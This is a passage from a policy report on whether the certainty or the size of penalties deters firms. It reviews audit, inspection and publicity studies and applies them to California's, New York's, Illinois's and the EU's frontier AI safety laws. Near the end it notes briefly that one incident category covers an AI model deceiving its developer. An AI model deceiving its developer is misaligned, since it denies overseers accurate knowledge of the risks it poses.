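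The first-year audits also found that people evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that third parties reported to the authority, but on 37% of the income they reported themselves. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes the country's low evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. Nobody randomised which income came with a third-party report, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the kinds of income. Third-party reports help only if the third party has no reason to hide the truth, and an auditor who relies on the firm for fees has a strong reason to do so.

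### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer rely on the companies they audit. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from an outside auditor that they chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send a report to the regulator.

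Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost roughly $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

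- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

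Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that auditors had been inventing results just inside the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers also found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit, compared with the 7% auditors had reported.

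The table shows how reporting changed under the new system. The first three rows cover all the main pollutants and are derived from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings over the limit, according to engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Violations auditors reported for every 100 the engineers found | 35 | 86 |
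| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the engineers did, which shows that some continued to understate pollution.

For the invented AI developer, an auditor with a 60% chance of noticing the skipped tests raised the detection probability from 19.6% to 31.4%, assuming he reported everything he found. If he reported only 35% of what he found, the probability would rise to just 23.7%, and if he reported 86%, it would rise to 29.7%. These reporting rates come from Indian pollution audits and may be quite wrong for AI, but they show how much of an audit's value can be lost when auditors don't report the violations they notice.

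Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The fall was larger for water pollution, at 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine and kept them in.

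Most plants barely changed. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings. The way the regulator penalised plants may explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, closure warnings and orders to cut off the plant's power, its most severe actions, made up fewer than 10% of the actions it took. At more than ten times the limit, they made up over 70%.

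Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly at plants where a heavy penalty was likely to follow. This fits the standard model, in which better detection achieves little if the penalty is trivial. It isn't proof, because the penalties weren't randomly assigned and the dirtiest plants may also have been the cheapest to clean up.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with occasional checks. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

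Some results help separate the effects of the reform's parts. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the reform didn't work merely by bringing in more honest auditors. Auditors under the new system also reported 0.26 standard deviations more pollution at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but everyone got it at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison of auditors with and without it.

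The evidence about the checks is weaker. After engineers had recently re-checked one of an auditor's plants, the auditor became more accurate at plants under the old system, where nobody had expected checks. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors realised that checks could happen anywhere.

The old rules already threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence and barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reporting was still widespread. The threat of a severe penalty seems to have deterred little when hardly anyone checked the readings. This is the study's closest evidence for Beccaria's claim about certainty. But the new system also changed who hired and paid the auditors, so its results can't be attributed to the checks alone.

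The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions and that the cost estimate is incomplete. The reform did not lead more plants to submit an audit, and about 30% in each group failed to submit one. In the longer run, the engineers might collude with the auditors they check.

There is a strong case against letting firms choose and pay their own auditors, because both arrangements gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to lie. Assigning a new auditor every year is harder to recommend in complicated industries, where an auditor may need a long time to understand the firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there, which would probably suit audits of AI developers. Re-checking audits is also harder outside pollution control, because an engineer can repeat a measurement at a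 chimney more easily than a judgement about whether a company's safety testing was adequate.

### More inspections from the same regulator

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat at the same time. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

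In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the extra inspections more than doubled a plant's chance of being cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, which were the plants that risked closure or losing their electricity. Most plants therefore probably risked little more than a warning from the extra citations. A law that doubled the number of inspections of AI developers could also achieve less than hoped if most visits led only to a warning letter.

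When Gujarat's inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on the worst offenders. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most might receive ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2018) estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) had estimated that inspections in the group with extra random visits cost plants about half as much, on average, as the regulator's usual ones, because fewer of them reached extreme polluters.

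These findings support giving inspectors discretion, but the comparison comes from a model and not directly from the experiment, and the regulator still had poor information about pollution. Honest audits could have helped it decide where to inspect. Discretion can also lead to favouritism, which random selection prevents, so a regulator might sensibly choose most visits itself and select the rest at random.

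### Nobody randomised the fine

In all five studies, both groups faced the same schedule of fines, so none of them can show whether the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. In Gujarat, for example, doubling the fines might have worked better than the extra inspections, or it might have had no effect.

The OSHA studies also don't isolate the effect of detection, because the visits included advice. A safety agency may not care why injuries fell, but the reason matters when applying the results to AI developers. If most of the benefit came from advice, inspecting AI developers might achieve less, because they often know more about their models than an inspector could teach them.

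A randomised trial of fines would be difficult to run, because a firm fined more than a similar one by lottery would probably appeal, and fines are so rare that the study would need a great many firms. A regulator could more easily copy the Danish letters and tell a random half of firms how large recent fines have been. Since most managers in the EPA survey who guessed the size of a fine were too low by a factor of ten, accurate information might make the threat seem much more severe without any change in the law.

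Levine's testimony contains one hint that large fines can affect firms that weren't fined. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Afterwards, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, presumably because the plants had begun recording injuries they used to omit. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the size of the fines and how much from the news that OSHA had started checking the records.

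## Observational studies of fines, publicity and undetected violations

Researchers can't fine firms at random, but a regulator's rules sometimes approximate random assignment. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affects others. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

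### The comparison around the cutoff

OSHA's press releases named the employer, described the violations and gave the penalty. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at the neighbours of each, meaning workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. A comparison with the average workplace would be misleading, because workplaces with penalties this large are worse than most, and their neighbours may be too.

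OSHA followed its rule loosely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, according to Johnson, and inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at the neighbours. If the release caused all of that difference, its own effect was

0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

or 73% of the average of 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.9. The effect was weaker further away, but within 50 km violations still fell by about 30%.

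The method would fail if firms or inspectors could move a penalty to one side of the cutoff. But OSHA never announced the cutoff, and Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports no bunching of penalties on either side of it. Tests at other, arbitrary amounts found no effect. Before 2009, the $40,000 cutoff had an effect only in the two regions that already used it. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, however close they were, which is consistent with managers learning of the releases from the trade press and local colleagues.

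The draft estimated that a press release had the same effect as at least 40 inspections. It counted only workplaces within 5 km, where inspectors made about 20 visits on average and compliance improved two to three times as much as it typically does after an inspection. The later figure is larger because it includes the many more workplaces within 50 km. Johnson (2022) explained in a talk that compliance at those workplaces improved 75% as much as it would have if OSHA had inspected each one.

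Press releases cannot replace inspections, because OSHA can issue one only after it has inspected a workplace and imposed a large penalty. Only about 1% of inspections ended in a penalty above the cutoff. The benchmark also counts only an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace. If ordinary inspections also deter violations at neighbouring workplaces, a press release is worth fewer than 210 of them. Johnson studied only the first few years of the policy, when publicity of this kind was new in most regions.

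### Does publicity work through detection or through severity?

Publicity can make a penalty more severe by adding to what the firm loses. If r is the cost of lost customers, staff and goodwill, the expected sanction becomes

p × (f + r)

With a $500 million fine and a detection probability (p) of 19.6%, the loss from bad publicity (r) would have to be another $520 million to cancel the hypothetical firm's $200 million gain. No statute caps r, so publicity is useful where the highest legal fine is too low. But the firm suffers this loss only if someone discovers the violation, so r is multiplied by p, just as the fine is.

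Publicity might also raise the chance of detection that managers perceive, or the actual chance. Managers who had never thought about OSHA may start to expect an inspection, and employees who read about a case may report their own employer.

Johnson favours the explanation based on reputation. In counties with above-average union membership, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 km, but it had no effect in other counties. Johnson interprets this to mean that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers improve safety to avoid this. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about a press release than a fine. It also cites Starbucks, which dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised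 the supplier's violations.

He also tested whether managers were simply learning which rules OSHA cared about. If so, they should have fixed the kinds of violation that the release described. Violations of those rules and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. The rules in the release accounted for fewer violations to begin with, so the proportional drop was larger for them (25%) than for the others (15%), and some learning seems likely.

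Another possible explanation for the union result is that unions protect workers who report violations, which raises the real chance of detection. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, analysed more than a million tips that OSHA received between 2003 and 2023. After a press release, tips about other workplaces in the same county and industry rose by about 15%, and the increase was concentrated in states with strong unions.

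Heese and Leonelli estimate that in the six months after the 554 releases they studied, there were about 400 extra tips, which led to 172 additional inspections, or roughly one for every three releases. That is far too few to explain why one release had the same effect as 210 inspections, unless managers feared tips much more than they had reason to. The rise in tips also disappeared after about six months, while Johnson found better compliance for three years. Publicity therefore seems to raise both the chance of detection and the severity of the penalty, and the second effect is probably larger.

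Heese and Leonelli also found that tips rose mainly when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme and when news outlets covered the story. An AI regulator may depend heavily on employees to learn what happened inside a company, so it could easily add a sentence to its releases explaining how to report a violation.

### When reputation costs more than the fine

Economists estimate a company's reputational loss by measuring how far its market value falls when its misconduct becomes public, then subtracting the fines and legal settlements. The remainder is the value of the future business that investors expect the company to lose.

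The size of the reputational loss depends heavily on the type of misconduct. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American companies that had misreported their finances. After excluding the fall in share prices that corrected their earlier inflation, they estimated the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was reputational.

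The usual explanation is that a firm's reputation suffers when it harms the people it does business with. Investors who have been lied to will demand better terms next time, but people living downstream of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, and its customers can go on buying as before. This fits Johnson's result, since unsafe conditions harm the firm's own workers, who can respond if they have enough bargaining power.

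One exception to the rule is BP, whose fuel sales and margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, although most of the damage was not to its customers. Still, a legislator would be taking a risk by assuming that bad publicity will punish an AI developer enough. A developer may lose customers if its model leaks their data, but skipping a test for hacking ability mostly endangers strangers, such as the people who depend on a power company, so the developer's customers may not leave.

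### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studies real fines using data on 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill reported its water pollution every month, whether or not an inspector came, so the records include violations that no inspector found. Mills could file false reports, but employees who lied risked prison. Reported pollution was also no higher when an inspector was present, which suggests most reports were honest.

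Shimshack and Ward found that when a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% on average across all the mills in that state over the following year, although the average fine was only $48,000. The fined mill responded only slightly more than the others, so general deterrence accounted for nearly all of the effect. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

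This result suggests that the part of p that mattered here was the chance of a penalty once a violation was detected. Because the mills reported on themselves, regulators already knew about most violations. They imposed only 24 fines in a period with 423 recorded violations, so the mills were uncertain whether a penalty would follow. Nagin's research on street crime suggests that being caught is what deters, but these mills were routinely caught and seem to have changed their conduct only when the regulator fined a mill.

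The main reason for caution is that the results rest on 24 fines from just eight regulators. A state that fined a mill may have been getting tougher in other ways at the same time, and the estimated effect of the fine would include the effects of those changes.

Shimshack and Ward also tried to measure whether the size of a fine matters. They found that a 1% larger fine reduced the chance of a violation by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce it by about 7%. This estimate mostly restates their finding that imposing any fine had a 64% effect, so it is weak evidence of how mills would respond to larger fines or whether certainty matters more than size. The model uses a single coefficient for the whole range from no fine to a $600,000 fine, and in most months no mill in the state had recently paid a fine. Multiplying that coefficient (0.046) by the logarithm of the average fine (10.8) gives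 0.50, almost exactly the effect they found for having any fine (0.51).

### Inspections with and without penalties

Studies of OSHA seem at first to show a similar pattern. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* covers 6,842 large manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. Injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but apparently did not fall after an inspection without one. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The declining effects of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injuries, 1979-1998*, also found that inspections with penalties worked better.

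Two details in Gray and Mendeloff's 2002 draft weaken the conclusion that fines make inspections effective. In the early 1980s, many inspectors began by checking a plant's injury records and left if its injury rate was below average, so many of the inspections without penalties consisted only of a records check. Also, a penalty came with a citation for a serious violation 95% to 99% of the time, and vice versa. Penalized plants therefore nearly always had a serious hazard to fix, so here too repairs could explain the fall in injuries.

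The effect also faded. Gray and Mendeloff estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They found the decline in almost every type of plant and could not fully explain it. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, concluded that the effect had grown again since the 1990s. An estimate from one decade therefore does not reliably predict the effect in the next, even for the same agency and industries.

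### Why inspected firms look worse

Because inspectors focus on plants where they expect violations, a simple comparison can suggest that enforcement causes violations. In the paper-mill data, before Shimshack and Ward corrected for this targeting, mills that had received a formal warning were significantly more likely to violate the rules over the next year. After the correction, the apparent effect was about three-quarters smaller and no longer statistically significant.

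One correction is to compare each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between good and bad firms. This doesn't correct for inspectors responding to a plant that is getting worse. When Gray and Mendeloff used a method that allows for this, their estimated reduction in injuries for the 1990s rose from 1% to about 7%. But the method needed complete injury records, which only 860 mostly large plants had. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found the expected link between enforcement and compliance only after allowing for the same problem. They also found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

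The effect of fines is also hard to measure because regulators impose the largest ones for the worst violations. A company that has just paid a record fine may go on violating more than others, even if the fine greatly reduced its violations.

### Comparing certainty and severity directly

Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, made what they describe as the first systematic comparison of certainty and severity for environmental compliance. They criticised earlier studies for using inspections to measure certainty, since most inspections don't lead to a penalty. Some studies had also measured severity by total fines, which depend on the number of fines as well as their size. Earnhart and Friesen instead measured how often federal authorities penalised plants and, separately, how large the penalties were. They used these measures to study wastewater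 from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001.

The answer depended on how strong enforcement already was:

- Where it was strong, raising either the chance or the size of a penalty reduced pollution, and raising the chance worked better.
- In the middle range, the results were mixed.
- Where it was weak, raising either one *increased* pollution, and raising the chance did more harm.

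They explain the last result by supposing that managers get some satisfaction from obeying the law voluntarily. A small threat takes away that satisfaction without giving managers much to fear. If this is right, an occasional trivial fine may be worse than none.

The certainty and severity of penalties also strengthened each other's effect, as the basic model predicts. Doubling the chance of a fine adds much more to the threat when the fine is $10 million than when it is $10,000.

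This is the best evidence from real penalties that certainty deters firms more than severity does, but it applies only where enforcement is already strong. It also conflicts with the other EPA-funded research, in which facilities responded equally to more likely fines and larger ones. The apparent harmful effect of weak enforcement could also arise because authorities stepped up enforcement where pollution was already rising.

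Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA can label a repeat offender a high-priority violator, which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how plants decide to invest in pollution control under this system. It estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but kept fines at the same overall level. This suggests that a regulator can get much more deterrence from the same fines by directing them at repeat offenders. The estimate doesn't show whether certainty or severity is responsible, because both rise when a plant gets the label. It also comes from a simulation of an untested policy.

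### What happens when only the maximum fine rises

The clearest test of whether larger penalties reduce violations would be a case where the legal maximum rose while inspections stayed the same. Shimshack and Ward report that Stafford (2002) found fewer violations of American hazardous-waste rules after the maximum penalty increased. But Stafford compared violations before and after the change and had no data on actual enforcement, so something else may have caused the drop.

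OSHA's maximum fines rose by 78% on 1 August 2016, which Claims Journal (2015) had described as the first increase in 25 years. According to JD Supra, the maximum rose from $7,000 to $12,471 for a serious violation and from $70,000 to $124,709 for a wilful or repeated one. There does not appear to be a convincing study of how the increase affected safety, although it looks like a good natural experiment.

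Such a study would be hard to do well. The increase applied to every workplace under federal OSHA on the same day, which left no obvious comparison group. OSHA had also begun requiring employers in 2015 to report any injury that put even one worker in hospital. Business Insurance's *OSHA fines spike on penalty overhaul* (2017) notes that reports of severe injuries rose from 10,395 in 2015 to 10,887 in 2016. Employers were still getting used to the new rule, so the rise doesn't show that higher fines caused injuries.

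Raising fines can also increase publicity. If the penalty for a violation rises from $25,000 to $44,500 and OSHA's cutoff for press releases stays at $40,000, OSHA will start publicising that violation. A researcher could then mistake the effect of the publicity for an effect of the larger fine.

Congress raised OSHA's maximum fines sevenfold in 1990, but the data don't show whether the increase improved safety. The effect of penalties on inspected plants was smallest in the years that followed, which could mean that the larger fines didn't work. But they could also have made all plants safer, which would have shrunk the difference between inspected plants and the rest. Injury rates in manufacturing fell by about a quarter during the 1990s, which is consistent with the second explanation.

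### Violations that nobody records

Suppose firms commit 1,000 violations a year and the authority finds 20% of them, or 200. The authority then doubles its detection rate to 40%, and firms respond by committing only 700. Recorded violations rise from 200 to 280, so the policy appears to have caused 80 more violations even though it prevented 300.

Heese and Leonelli and Johnson found this kind of contrast. After a press release, OSHA cited more violations in the area because more workers sent tips, yet inspectors found fewer violations per visit. Counting violations per visit can also mislead. If press releases prevent accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, inspectors have less reason to go there, and the workplaces they do visit will look safer than before even if none of them has changed. Johnson therefore repeated his analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance,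 and got similar results.

Researchers can avoid the problem with a measure that doesn't depend on the authority. Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days. The gap in pollution was largest when a city was in danger of breaching the federal limit.

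An average of 1.6% is small, but it shows that polluters and officials respond to being watched even when the law and the penalties are the same every day. They also go back to their usual conduct as soon as the monitors switch off. An examiner who visits an AI developer on dates fixed a year ahead may likewise see its testing at its best. Surprise visits would avoid this, though they aren't always legal. In the period Shimshack and Ward studied, regulators could not inspect mills purely at random, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with a mill's managers beforehand.

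*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. If these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, and that about 10% of large listed companies are committing fraud in any year. The true share detected may be even lower, since the new auditors probably missed some frauds.

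The one-third figure is higher than the 19.6% assumed for the invented firm, but it covers only the first of the four steps, the chance that somebody notices. If the other three steps were as likely as they are for the invented firm, p would be about 13%.

Estimates for cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices, look lower, but they measure the chance of being caught in a given year. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, put the annual chance that US authorities would catch a cartel at 13% to 17%. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts six years has a 62% chance of being caught. These figures are upper limits, because Bryant and Eckard had data only on cartels that the authorities caught, and others may have been much better at hiding.

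The difference between the yearly and total risk of being caught matters for AI developers too. A developer that skips its tests can be found out for as long as the model is in use and former employees remember what happened. A 5% chance of discovery each year adds up to about 23% over five years, provided the records survive and the law still allows a penalty by then.

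## Penalties and detection powers in frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models, and the EU's AI Act covers many of the same models. The three states cap penalties at $1 million or $3 million per violation, so a violation that saves a developer much more than that can be profitable even if the state is certain to prove it. The EU can fine a developer a percentage of its turnover. All four laws depend heavily on developers' own reports.

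### Four laws and a bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are developers of these models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

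New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions and much of the same wording, but the Illinois act adds a yearly audit. The EU AI Act puts similar duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A New York bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would go further than any of them. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). PYMNTS reports that its fines would accumulate daily.

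| Law | Status in December 2026 | Highest penalty | Enforced by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, with a new state AI office |
| Illinois's Act | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general |
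| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Bill | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Attorney general and the state AI office |

These are maximum penalties. Each of the three state laws ties the amount to the severity of the violation or leaves it to a court, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

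The state penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. In California and New York, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report serious incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the acts' penalty sections don't cover it. A well-funded company with no product on sale could therefore train a very capable model and face no fine under either act. RAISE Act 2.0 would close this gap by covering any company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years.

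### Minutes of revenue

In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was about $70 billion. If that uncertain figure is right, OpenAI takes in about $133,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Time needed to earn it at $70 billion a year |
| --- | --- |
| $1 million (first violation in any of the three states) | 7.5 minutes |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 22.5 minutes |
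| $90 million (30 days of a repeat violation under RAISE Act 2.0) | 11 hours |
| $2.1 billion (3% of turnover) | 11 days |

Deterrence depends on the gain from a violation, though, not on revenue. With a $1 million cap and a 19.6% chance of detection, the hypothetical firm faces an expected sanction of $196,000 for a violation that saves it $200 million. Certain detection would raise the expected sanction to only $1 million, or 0.5% of the gain.

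The penalty cap may be high enough for the simplest duties, such as publishing a framework. A developer saves little by not publishing one, and anyone can see that it is missing from the developer's website. The cap is more likely to be too low for the duty to follow the framework, because skipping weeks of tests can save a great deal and nobody outside the company can see it.

Legislators considered higher caps. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The original figures would have deterred more small violations, but even $30 million is only 15% of the $200 million that the invented firm saves. An earlier California bill capped penalties at 10% of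 the cost of computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A first fine under that bill could have matched the firm's savings only if the model's computation cost at least $2 billion.

### When a low cap could still deter

A prosecutor might count several violations. A developer that skips tests its framework promises, then writes its safety report as if it had run them, has broken its framework and made a false statement. Repeating the claim in a later filing could be a third violation. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million in California. It would be $7 million in New York and another $7 million in Illinois, if the courts treated the second and third as later violations. The three states together could then collect up to $17 million, less than a tenth of the gain.

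California would have to prove 200 violations for its penalties alone to reach $200 million. If the probability of detection is 19.6%, the penalty upon detection would have to cover about 1,020 violations for the developer's expected penalty to reach that amount. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court could conceivably count each day or each affected model separately, but a developer has little reason to expect that.

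The other possibility is that a proved violation costs the developer more than the fine, for example because people harmed by the model use the state's findings in their own lawsuits. None of the state acts lets private citizens sue over a breach of the safety duties, but California and New York expressly leave other legal duties in place. These other losses would have to reach about $1.02 billion to make skipping the tests unprofitable for the invented firm. Evidence on polluters suggests that lost customers may not account for much of that.

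Even small fines can deter violations. At the paper mills Shimshack and Ward studied, violations fell sharply after fines that averaged only $48,000. A first fine under SB 53 might likewise persuade developers that the state is watching. But a mill might cut its pollution by taking a little more care, while a delay of a few weeks could cost an AI developer in a race hundreds of millions of dollars. Earnhart and Friesen also found that where enforcement was weak, making it slightly stronger was associated with more pollution.

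### Daily fines and a share of turnover

Under RAISE Act 2.0, the penalty would depend on how long a violation lasted. If the days were counted from the violation itself rather than from the date the state noticed it, longer concealment would raise the maximum penalty. A first violation hidden for a year would cost up to $365 million, and a repeat violation up to $1.1 billion. At a detection probability of 19.6%, the expected sanction for the repeat violation would be about $215 million, just enough to cancel the invented firm's gain. For a repeat violation lasting 30 days, though, the maximum is $90 million, so a violation worth $200 million to the firm would be profitable even if detection were certain.

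A daily fine works best for a duty that a developer can still carry out, such as filing a missing report. It works less well for skipped tests, because if the developer has already released the model, a court would have to decide whether the violation ended on release day, ended when someone later ran the tests, or has not ended.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover. At 3% of turnover, it exceeds $1.02 billion once turnover passes about $34 billion. A fine of $1.02 billion would cancel the hypothetical firm's gain if the chance of detection were 19.6%. The same maximum applies if a company refuses a request for information or gives a misleading answer. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for lying about compliance.

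The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which helps companies that are growing quickly. A developer that took in $20 billion last year and now earns at an annual rate of $70 billion faces a maximum fine of $600 million, or less than 1% of its current revenue. A company that hasn't started selling anything has no turnover, so its maximum is €15 million. The daily fines in RAISE Act 2.0 would threaten such a company far more.

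The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a fine near the maximum for a first offence seems unlikely. But it can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost a company that depends on one flagship model more than the fine. Similarly, under RAISE Act 2.0, the state AI office could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York.

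### What developers have to report

The table shows how each authority could learn of a violation.

| Law | Incident reports | Regular reports on internal use | Outside audits | Other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Within 15 days | Summaries, normally every three months | None required | Protection for some whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | Summaries, normally every three months | None required | Registration; attorney general's whistleblower portal |
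| Illinois's Act | Within 72 hours | Summaries, normally every three months | Every year from 2028 | Registration; protection for some whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | A general safety framework, under a voluntary code | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models | Information requests; the EU's general whistleblower law |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Within 72 hours, including for large rises in risk | Quarterly, on automated research | Every year, by state-licensed examiners | A senior officer certifies filings |

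All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so the developer can't easily gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

The definition of an incident limits reporting more than the deadline does. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which published *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* alongside proposed amendments to SB 53, points out that three of California's four categories of incident require physical harm to have happened already. A developer has to report the theft of its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if somebody is injured or killed as a result. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially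 increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can't judge with confidence. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

Skipping a safety test is not an incident under any of these laws, so incident reporting does not raise the chance of catching the hypothetical firm until the model hurts somebody.

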